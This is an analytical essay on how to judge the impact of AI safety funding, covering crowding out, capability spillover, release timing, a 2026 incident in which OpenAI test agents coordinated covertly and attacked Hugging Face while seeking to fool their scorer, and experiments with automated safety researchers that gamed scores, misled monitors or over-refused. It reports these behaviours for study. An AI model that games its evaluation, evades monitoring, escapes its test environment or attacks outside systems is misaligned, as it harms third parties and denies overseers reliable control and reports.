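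A large funder could find out more by listing every method its grantees produced in a given year, before anyone knew which had succeeded. Two years later, it could ask each developer which methods the company had tested, which it now used, and which it had already been building its own version of. Some companies would refuse to answer, and those that had adopted the fewest methods would have the most reason to refuse.

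## How companies and governments respond to funded safety work

Even if a developer adopts a grantee's method and it works as intended, AI may end up no safer, because companies and governments change what they do in response. The developer may drop its own project on the same problem, or release its next model sooner because the model now looks safer. Legislators who hear of fewer accidents may lose interest in regulation. The curve S(x) should therefore show the level of safety after everyone has adjusted, which may be higher or lower than the level the research achieved at first.

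### Crowding out

A grant crowds out company money when it pays for work that a company would have funded anyway. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a forum post from September 2026, explains this with a simple model. AI companies profit from some safety research, because accidents bring lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity. A company therefore spends on safety until another dollar spent on it earns no more than another dollar spent on capability. If a donor supplies some of the research, the company reaches that point with less of its own money and spends what it saved on something else.

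Suppose a developer wants $100 million of research on monitoring its agents, and a donor pays a nonprofit $10 million for part of it (the numbers are invented). The developer cuts its own spending to $90 million, the total stays at $100 million, and most of the spare $10 million probably goes into making models more powerful. More generally, if the developer cuts c dollars for every dollar of outside work, a grant of d dollars adds

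d × (1 − c)

dollars' worth of research. Here c is 1 and the grant adds nothing. A donor who gave $150 million would still add $50 million, because the developer can't spend less than zero.

c can be 1 only if the outside work is as useful to the company as its own, the company knows about the work and trusts it, and the company sets its safety budget purely by commercial return. Much outside research doesn't meet these conditions. For example, a company won't cut its budget because of a paper it has never heard of. c can also be negative if an outside team finds a flaw that the company has to spend money fixing.

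The post's author doesn't think crowding out has mattered much so far, because until recently companies had little commercial reason to do work relevant to existential risk. They have more reason now, so a grant for something a company might produce itself within months is worth less than before. The author still wants people who care about catastrophe to take safety jobs at AI companies, since people who don't might improve a score by hiding a problem, which would leave the model deceptive.

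A company with a commercial reason to study a problem may still not study it properly. In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) criticise a programme in which OpenAI offered up to $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health. Individual grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, while the median research grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024. OpenAI also withheld its records of how people use its products, which researchers needed more than the money. The paper is an opinion piece, and OpenAI might dispute its account of the company's motives, but the gap in grant size is clear. Matias and Epps also say that grieving families who blame a technology company refuse to talk to scientists it has paid. Company money, whatever the amount, is therefore a poor substitute for a donor's in research that depends on those families.

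### Safety research that makes AI more capable

The usual example of capability spillover is training on human feedback. Alignment researchers wanted to teach AI systems goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful and honest answer. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate model learns to give each answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

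1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores two points higher than answer B, people should prefer A about 88 percent of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score well.

This technique turned models that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions, and it became a standard step in building commercial chatbots. One proxy count found 25 papers on the subject in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, a 71-fold increase, while safety papers in general increased about 11-fold. The count measures researchers' interest rather than harm, and many of the later authors were probably trying to build better products.

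Critics argue that training with human feedback helped start the commercial race by making chatbots worth paying for. Whether that outweighs the safety benefit depends on how much sooner powerful systems will arrive as a result, and how much the lost time would have reduced the risk. Suppose a technique cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point but brings powerful AI forward by three months, and each month of extra preparation would have cut the chance by 0.2 points. The technique still lowers the chance by 0.4 points overall. If it brings powerful AI forward by six months, it raises the chance by 0.2 points. Nobody has reliable estimates of either the risk reduction or the lost time for human feedback.

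The best reply is that companies would soon have found a method this profitable on their own. That seems likely, but it reduces the donors' credit for the benefits as much as their blame for the harm. Funders also can't simply avoid research with commercial value, because developers are most willing to adopt methods that improve their products. Research that nobody can sell carries less risk of spillover, but its results are more likely to be published but never used.

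### Earlier release

Safety research may also lead a company to release a dangerous system that it would otherwise have held back. Economists have looked for a similar reaction among drivers after governments introduced car safety rules. For example, a developer might release any model that it thinks has less than a 5 percent risk of causing a catastrophe. That limit is too high for society, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not the developer's shareholders. If a new model carries a risk of 8 percent and safety research reduces it to 4 percent, the developer releases the model, so the research has raised the risk from zero to 4 percent.

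This assumes that the developer would have kept to its limit. Let q be the chance that it would have released the model with 8 percent risk anyway, perhaps because a rival was about to release one. The expected risk is 8q percent without the research and 4 percent with it, so the research lowers the risk if q is more than one half.

OpenAI's Astra model gives some idea of q. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on Astra because the model might be capable of very serious cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, but judged the new safeguards good enough for release. In one set of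 tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The safeguards therefore helped to end the delay, as the argument predicts. But OpenAI had said in August that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), which suggests a high q. The safety work probably had more effect on when OpenAI released the model, and with what protections, than on whether it released the model at all.

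The argument is more worrying if safety is all-or-nothing. A partly successful research programme still helps if each improvement removes some danger. But a method that fixes the visible faults of today's models and fails completely on much more capable ones may encourage companies to trust those later models when they shouldn't.

Safeguards take time and computing power, so careful developers who adopt them may lose ground to careless ones. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computing it monitors, an expense a rival could avoid. Users can also switch models when safeguards block their work. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards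 couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, instead.

### Small failures as warnings

*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* also argues that visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of risk, so they put more effort into safety. That effort reduces the number of failures, people relax, and the effort falls again. The paper compares this to a thermostat. When a donor pays for work that prevents visible failures, others put less effort into safety, just as the heating turns down when someone lights a fire in a heated room.

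How much of the donor's work is lost depends on the strength of the reaction. Suppose that the number of failures is inversely proportional to total safety effort, and that companies increase their own effort by k percent when failures rise by 1 percent. If donors start from nothing, the first dollar they spend adds

1 / (1 + k)

dollars of total effort. If companies ignore failures, k is 0 and the whole dollar counts. If k is 1, the dollar adds 50 cents, and if k is 4, it adds 20 cents. This sketch never cancels the donation entirely, so the author's conclusion that such work may be mostly useless requires companies to react very strongly.

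The author also suggests that preventing failures might do some harm, because a serious but contained accident could lead governments to agree on a treaty. Suppose better containment lowers the chance of such an accident from 40 to 30 percent. If one accident in four would lead to a treaty, and a treaty would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, the containment work raises that risk by 0.25 points by making a treaty less likely. It is worth doing only if it reduces the risk by more than that in other ways.

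The argument leads to odd advice about timing. The author would prefer companies to start using control measures, which limit what a misbehaving model can do, only once models could take over the world without them. But the author is unsure how long the measures take to set up, or when companies should begin. A company may prevent a useful warning by starting too early, but if it starts too late, it may have no chance to correct the mistake.

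Other objections are that accidents hurt people who never agreed to serve as a warning, and that governments may respond with bad laws or none. Researchers can also raise awareness by demonstrating a danger in a laboratory. The author agrees that demonstrations help, though they may also lead companies to fix a problem before it becomes a public warning. The argument doesn't apply to research that leaves the number of visible failures unchanged, such as work on how countries could check each other's compliance with a treaty.

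### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

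*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes smaller, earlier warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff closed some of the gaps and testing resumed, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or its significance.

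This supports the claim that a large public failure can make a company act when arguments and minor faults have not. It is weaker evidence that preventing small failures delays action, because OpenAI's small failures led to little action. Better monitoring in May might have stopped the attack or made the early signs impossible to ignore. Some safety research therefore gives people in charge more warnings while reducing the number of accidents.

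### What the incident changed and what grants paid for

Several changes at AI companies seem at first to be results of the incident, but their dates and causes differ.

| Change | When | What the incident contributed | What earlier safety work contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | After the incident | One of the two causes that OpenAI gave | OpenAI's own tests suggested that Astra might be dangerous |
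| Anthropic looked for similar cases and reported three | July | OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search | Unclear |
| Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy | From early April | Nothing | The company's security team led the effort |
| Staff from METR and Redwood investigated the agents' behaviour | Report on 26 August | The reason for the investigation | Organisations with the right expertise |
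| OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators | November | Public and political pressure | Evaluators who were ready to do the work |

Even OpenAI's pause was only partly a response to the break-in. Astra took no part in the attack, and OpenAI would have had some reason to slow down even if the attack had not happened. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which models used tools, and began to rewrite its main safety framework. It has not published the total cost of these measures. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. The pauses and the extra monitoring probably cost far more, so the incident may well have moved more money into safety in a few weeks than most grants ever do.

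Anthropic's transfer of engineers counts against the simple view that companies increase safety work only after a public disaster. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company acted because its Mythos model had become an attractive target for attackers and its own use of AI agents was growing fast. In April, Anthropic also stopped changing its training tasks for about a month after finding that models were learning to cheat on some of them. It flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks. Anthropic had seen warning signs in its own training runs, but no public disaster had forced it to act.

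Anthropic then tested whether such work prevents accidents by training a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that flawed training tasks can cause this behaviour. It is weaker evidence of the April effort's value, because it compared the ordinary models with one trained on a high concentration of flawed tasks, not with the model Anthropic would have built without that effort. The April effort also did not cover tests run by outside organisations, where the three cases reported in July took place.

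After July, Anthropic paused some cyber tests and, for several weeks, its riskier training, but it did not adopt OpenAI's wider pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Earlier safety work had either made a wider pause unnecessary, if Anthropic was right, or produced false confidence, as the argument about earlier release would predict.

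Donors' money contributed most clearly to the outside inquiry, on which METR and Redwood produced a joint report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and METR took no payment from OpenAI. The cost of six days is trivial beside Redwood's $36 million grant, but a funder can't hire experienced investigators only for the week of an accident. OpenAI also had help from CrowdStrike, a commercial security firm, so it could buy much of the security analysis on the market. It is less clear who else would have studied why the agents cooperated. Wijk and colleagues also explained the agents' motives somewhat differently from OpenAI, putting more weight on the attempt to understand the scoring program and less on the search for answers.

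The inquiry did not examine OpenAI's planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators could tell readers if it had removed anything important. A second exercise led more directly to a change in safety. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. If so, donors' money had led to a safety improvement as well as research findings, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. It is also unknown whether OpenAI, which was expanding the system at the time, would soon have found the flaws itself.

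Dividing the credit for the inquiry into percentages would be a mistake. The inquiry needed an incident to investigate, and there might have been no independent investigation of the agents' reasoning without the nonprofits. When a result needs both an accident and a donor, each could appear responsible for 100 percent of it, because removing either one removes the whole result. A funder can say that the grant made the inquiry possible, but can't claim credit for the pauses and the new monitoring, most of which OpenAI would probably have introduced anyway.

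In November, California sued OpenAI over 80 alleged losses of control, including the break-in, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI then announced agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. It linked the agreements to a voluntary accord it had signed at the White House. Donors had helped build some of these evaluators, but Goodfire had raised its money from investors.

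### When political money provokes opposition

If public pressure has so much influence on companies, donors may prefer to fund that pressure instead of research. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* recommends this, and expects technology companies to respond by spending more on lobbying. It argues that advocates would still make a net gain, because the public distrusts the companies and extra lobbying has diminishing returns.

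Leicht is much less confident. In the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, the political network Public First and a rival group, Leading the Future, both spent heavily, the first to elect Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety, and the second to stop him. Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won. Leicht points out that Bores lost despite $19 million in support. He also argues that opponents can often defeat a concentrated campaign with a fraction of its budget, and that fights like this one have led congressional leaders to encourage members not to take positions on AI.

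One primary is weak evidence, because Bores might have done worse without the money, and Leicht accepts that the fight raised Bores's profile. Leicht's other example is about losing possible allies. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted a bill that would have created national rules for frontier AI and strengthened the federal body that tests models, in exchange for overriding many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one of them ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who admits he liked the draft, worries that other politicians will conclude it is safer to avoid the subject.

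Leicht proposes funding many separate organisations with ties to different parties and different ideas about what the law should require. Opponents would then find it harder to portray AI safety as the project of one small circle of donors. The argument for concentrating the money is that a movement with a single demand and a broad coalition may be the only kind that can pass a law. Leicht takes this seriously, but thinks further money achieves little once a group has found a message that works and a few politicians to support it. The dispute matters to research funders because politicians may not distinguish between a research institute and a campaign group with the same donors.

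### Work that companies have no reason to do

Crowding out and capability spillover are least likely when a company can't sell the work, doesn't need it to avoid embarrassment, and couldn't do it credibly itself. All three conditions hold for independent investigations, research on verifying treaties, and some attempts to align systems far more capable than today's.

In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports the company's view that outside teams can explore ideas that don't fit any one organisation's plans. The fund, which had raised more than £27 million, typically gives between £50,000 and £1 million to projects in fields including game theory and cryptography. OpenAI's contribution shows that companies will pay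 for some outside research, but not very much, since $7.5 million would have covered less than four hours of Anthropic's computing in early 2026.

A company with no reason to do safety research may also have no reason to use it, so a funder needs to know who else would put the results into practice, such as a regulator who could require a safeguard or governments that might negotiate a treaty. Regulators and governments may not act until an accident happens. But a method for verifying a treaty could take years to develop, so governments that wanted one quickly after an accident could use only what researchers had already finished.

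## Experiments that spend computing power on safety research

Funders usually have to wait for more safety research, because researchers need years of training and someone has to find and assess their projects. If AI agents can do the research, funders can get more of it almost at once by paying for computing power. The return is also easier to measure than a grant's, because experimenters know roughly what they spent and can score the same model before and after the agents' work, so a higher score can't come from switching to a more capable model.

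Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme have run several such experiments. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. The reports on two later experiments also give their costs.

### What $18,000 bought

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents a problem that resembles people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small, weak model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and the agents must use those labels to train a stronger model. The score is

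(trained model − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and the ceiling is 80 percent, a trained model that reaches 70 percent scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 an hour. At $150 an hour, the rate a later Anthropic experiment paid human researchers, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have cost about $17,000. The agents got a much better score for similar money, although they were free to invent new methods while the people were adjusting known ones.

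The gain didn't carry over well to a commercial model. One of the agents' better methods, which had scored 0.78 in the experiment, improved Claude Sonnet 4 by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the method badly. The 0.97 may also be somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. On a set of mathematics problems, the agents found that the most common answer was often correct, which let them score well without solving the intended problem.

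### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers a wider range of problems. Anthropic first published the paper in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to describe and measure.

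| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that is disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | Says something it "knows" is false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
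| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a measure of the goal instead of the goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method and wrote a short description of it. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one high-end chip and shared the result with the other agents. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving. They could not train the model on answers from Claude or any other stronger model.

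Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.7 had closed a quarter of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. Closing 80, 50 and 10 percent of three gaps gives 34 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 47 percent. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero.

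The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. The top-ranked method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every case they reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke another. Together, these results are much better evidence that the methods work than a higher score on a single familiar test.

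Using several benchmarks mattered a lot. When a team worked on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 percent on a second, and it made the model worse on a third.

### Checks for gaming the score

The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions. The unseen benchmark was stored under a separate user account they could not read. Before each training run, a Claude monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or a stronger model's answers. Another monitor checked that the code matched the agent's description, which the agent could not change after seeing the result.

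After the runs, a monitor searched the records of all 1,601 proposed methods and found cheating in 39, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents had imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the monitor that approved methods. The paper reports none of the 39 as a success. But Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and the final review for cheating, so the two may have shared blind spots. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

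The check for lost capability was fairly weak. It rejected a method only if the model became clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, and it used so few test questions that it could miss a drop of more than ten points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten reported models. The drops were within the margin of error, but their consistency suggests that the methods did make the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

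### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had an average of two and a half years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic's summary.

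The paper does not call this a direct comparison, because the agents could test and revise their ideas and the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good the method is. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by 3 points, the top one would look about 8 points better than it was. That is far too little to explain the result for deception, but it could matter where the gap was small. The people may also not have been the strongest in the field, and those at leading companies would have had more time and resources.

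The agents cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a person, but the $4 covers only the use of Claude. It leaves out the chips used to train and test the small models and the people who built the benchmarks and the system. The $22 an hour in the April experiment included training, so it is probably a better guide. Even at that rate, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $700, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

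In 30 runs with a human starting idea and 30 without, the agents' scores were similar, but both groups had access to years of published human research. In the April experiment, giving each agent a different starting direction had improved results a lot, so it is still unclear how much human guidance helps.

### Did more computing power buy more safety?

The paper reports no controlled test of different computing budgets, such as giving the same team half or twice as many chips. It does show how scores changed as the agents kept working. In each of two larger runs, twelve agents used 96 chips for a week, or about 16,000 chip-hours, to try to fix ten problems at once in bigger open models. The score, out of 100, combined how many problems improved and by how much.

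On the smaller of the two models, the best score was 17.1 after one day and 21.6 after seven, so the last six days added an average of about 0.7 points each. On the larger model, the best score rose from 20.2 after one day to 38.7, but the agents did not improve on it in the last 80 hours. By the end of both runs, the marginal return was far below the average, although an extra week on another problem might have returned more.

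The agents got higher scores only by making the models refuse too much. One method for the smaller model scored 48, more than twice the eventual winner's score, but the experimenters rejected it because the model had started to refuse harmless requests. A funder who paid for the score alone would have counted it as the best result of the week.

Results from Petri, which rates bad behaviour from 1 to 10, give some reason to doubt that the last gains in benchmark scores matter much. The untrained model scored 8.7 for prompt injection. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking brought this down to 2.5, and the best method brought it down to 2.1. For deception, the middle and best methods were about equally good. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these two failures, so they treat the levelling-off as an open question. The small models or the 30 minutes of training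 could also have limited the gains.

More attempts didn't make up for a bad restriction on the search either. In a series of runs on sycophancy, one team could use any training data but only a simple training technique. It proposed more methods than any other team and finished last, closing 4.5 percent of the gap, compared with 26.4 percent for a team without restrictions.

The test closest to a real product used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried more than 50 sets of training data over about 60 hours. Its best set, of about 2,400 examples, raised the early version to 65 percent on a Petri measure of alignment, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. If that result holds more widely, a small amount of automated work could replace much of an expensive process. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and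 Sonnet 5 chose its data using the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

### Research without a checkable score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions with no score to improve. The questions were central to two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each, and the original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

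One question, from a team at the UK AI Security Institute, was relevant to safety. The team asked whether researchers could break a model's "persona" into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave the first paper 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found the experiments badly chosen and the writing very hard to follow. In the second paper, the agent tried a few methods of detecting the problem from inside the model, failed, and concluded that no method could work.

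The agents' early ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own. They were weaker at deciding what to do when an idea wasn't working. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly told both agents that their drafts weren't good enough, the agents added qualifications and made smaller claims instead of starting again.

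Money was not the constraint, since each agent had $3,000 to spend on using Claude, plus separate credit for chips, and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up the same budget in just over two days and failed in much the same way. Just as the field is short of good projects, these agents seem unable to turn a larger budget into better research.

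Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Some reviewers were also co-authors of the study, whose core team includes people known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close. The team disclosed this and published the reviews. The agents also had much less time than the original authors, and a newer model might do better. But the reviewers objected to basic choices of data and reasoning, so bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections.

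| Experiment | Reported cost | How the researchers judged success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | About $18,000 in total | Accuracy on held-out questions | 0.97, against 0.23 for people tuning known methods |
| Chen and colleagues | About $4 per agent-hour, without chips | Several safety benchmarks, then an audit | Improvement on all ten failures |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Up to $3,000 per paper, plus chips | Review by experts on the question | Two rejections |

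The last two experiments used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so their different results probably owe more to the tasks than to the agents' general ability. An agent with a score to improve can try 150 methods and keep the best without knowing why it works, but an agent without one has to judge for itself which results matter and when to give up on an idea. Money therefore buys safety research fairly easily where people have already agreed on a good test, and much less easily where nobody agrees what a solution would look like, as in much of the work on controlling systems more capable than people.

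Wen and colleagues accept that the bottleneck is moving from having ideas to designing tests. The $0.22 billion of safety philanthropy in 2025 would have paid for about 12,000 experiments like theirs at $18,000 each, but nobody has 12,000 good safety tests to run them on. Making tests still requires human work. Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 answers by hand before accepting each benchmark, and they note that no benchmark exists for an unknown failure.

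### Trusting the results

An agent whose mistakes look like success could do more harm than one that visibly fails and wastes money. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could happen even if no agent tries to sabotage the research. Many parts of alignment research are hard to check, so people and agents may both miss the same systematic errors and conclude that the next, more powerful system is safe.

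Cheap research could make this worse. For example, suppose reviewers approve 90 percent of sound safety arguments and 40 percent of unsound ones. If half of the arguments they receive are sound, an approved argument has a 69 percent chance of being sound. If agents then submit so many weaker arguments that only one in ten is sound, that chance falls to 20 percent. In this case, more spending would produce more approved safety research, but readers would have less reason to trust it.

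Better reviewers would help, and AI might provide them. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether they would have recognised a good one.

The agents doing the research might also sabotage it deliberately, since they are the kind of system whose safety is in question. After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for that behaviour. An automated researcher that trains models to pass audits could leave in place any problems the audits miss. The risk is smaller for problems like the ten in the August experiment, because outsiders can test a trained model without trusting the agent that trained it.

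### The same tools for capability research

An agent that can raise a safety score can also raise a score for mathematics or programming. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat human experts at tasks such as training small language models faster. Capability research may gain more from automation than safety research, because its results are often easier to measure. Chen and colleagues share this concern. Their agents got an answer after 30 minutes of training, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days.

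The benefit of automating safety research could disappear if automation speeds up capability research more. Suppose safety researchers need 24 months to solve a problem that will become dangerous in 36 (again, the numbers are invented). If automation makes safety research twice as fast and capability research three times as fast, the solution and the danger will both arrive in 12 months, and the one-year margin will be gone.

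That argument counts more against automating research in general than against paying for safety experiments. AI companies are already automating capability research, and a donor who buys computing power for safety research shifts the balance toward safety. The danger is greater if the donor pays for better research agents, which a company could use for anything. But restricting the agents can also hinder safety research. Anthropic deliberately limited its Fable 5 model's ability to do advanced AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test whether it would have written a better safety paper.

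The donor's money could also replace money the companies would otherwise have spent, since developers have commercial reasons to fix several of the ten failures, such as hallucination and prompt injection. Developers have less reason to pay for tests of behaviour that hasn't yet caused trouble, and agents can't start working on that behaviour until someone has written the tests.

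## Evidence from other fields on research money and outcomes

Governments have funded medical research for decades and have counted road and air deaths for even longer. Researchers can use these records to check some of the links between spending and safety that AI safety funders have to assume. Medicine has the best evidence on whether money produces useful results, and transport has better evidence on whether those results make people safer.

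### What an extra $10 million produced

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest single funder of medical research. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) asked whether NIH grants lead companies to patent more inventions. Comparing well-funded subjects with poorly funded ones would not answer this. After the cancer drug Gleevec succeeded, for example, both the NIH and drug companies had reason to spend more on the science behind it, so patents in that subject could have risen along with grants even if the grants had no effect on patenting.

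The NIH's funding rules offer a way around the problem. About 180 committees, each covering one branch of science, rank grant applications. An institute responsible for one disease area, such as the National Cancer Institute, merges the rankings from different committees and funds applications in order until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so which of them get funded is close to random.

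Azoulay and colleagues defined a research area as one disease, studied through one branch of science, in one year. They looked at the 25 applications on either side of each cutoff, where about half of an area's applications should succeed. In their simplified example, cancer research on cell signalling has five applications near the cutoff, each for $2 million, so its expected funding is $5 million. Only two succeed, and it gets $4 million. Cancer research on tumour physiology has the same expected funding but gets $6 million. These $1 million differences are due to luck, and the researchers used such differences across 14,085 research areas to estimate how many patents the extra money produced.

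Two checks suggest the windfalls were luck. An area's windfall in one year did not predict its funding in the year before or after, though it probably would have if the area had been growing more promising. Among 8,704 funded grants near the cutoff, the higher-ranked ones did not lead to significantly more papers or patents.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 more company patents. The count included patents that drew on similar research, regardless of who funded it, so the total would have stayed the same if NIH money had only replaced company money. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent range from about zero to 5.4. A comparison that did not rely on luck gave a similar and much more precise estimate of 3.2.

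In percentage terms, 10 percent more funding produced about 4.4 percent more patents. That is an elasticity estimated from data, which AI safety lacks, but it stops at patents. The same $10 million led to only about 0.054 patents on approved drugs, and an approved drug has about eight patents on average. With lifetime sales of $3.47 billion per drug, the extra sales come to

0.054 / 8 × $3.47 billion ≈ $23.4 million

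or $2.34 per dollar of funding. Sales are a poor measure of health, since a drug may be worth far more to patients than its price, or less. Azoulay and colleagues sensibly declined to turn the figure into a rate of return.

Over half of the extra patents were mainly for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so a funder who judged cancer grants only by cancer drugs would have missed most of their effect. An AI safety funder could make the same mistake. In medicine, though, unintended results are mostly welcome, such as a heart drug that comes out of cancer research. Safety research could lead to a more powerful AI model, which may not be welcome.

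In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy introduces a study he co-wrote of grants that a smaller budget would have put at risk. The study concludes that NIH support made possible the science behind most drug discoveries. This is evidence that the least favoured grants can matter, although a drug's link to a grant doesn't rule out that someone else would have done the work.

### The NIH doubling

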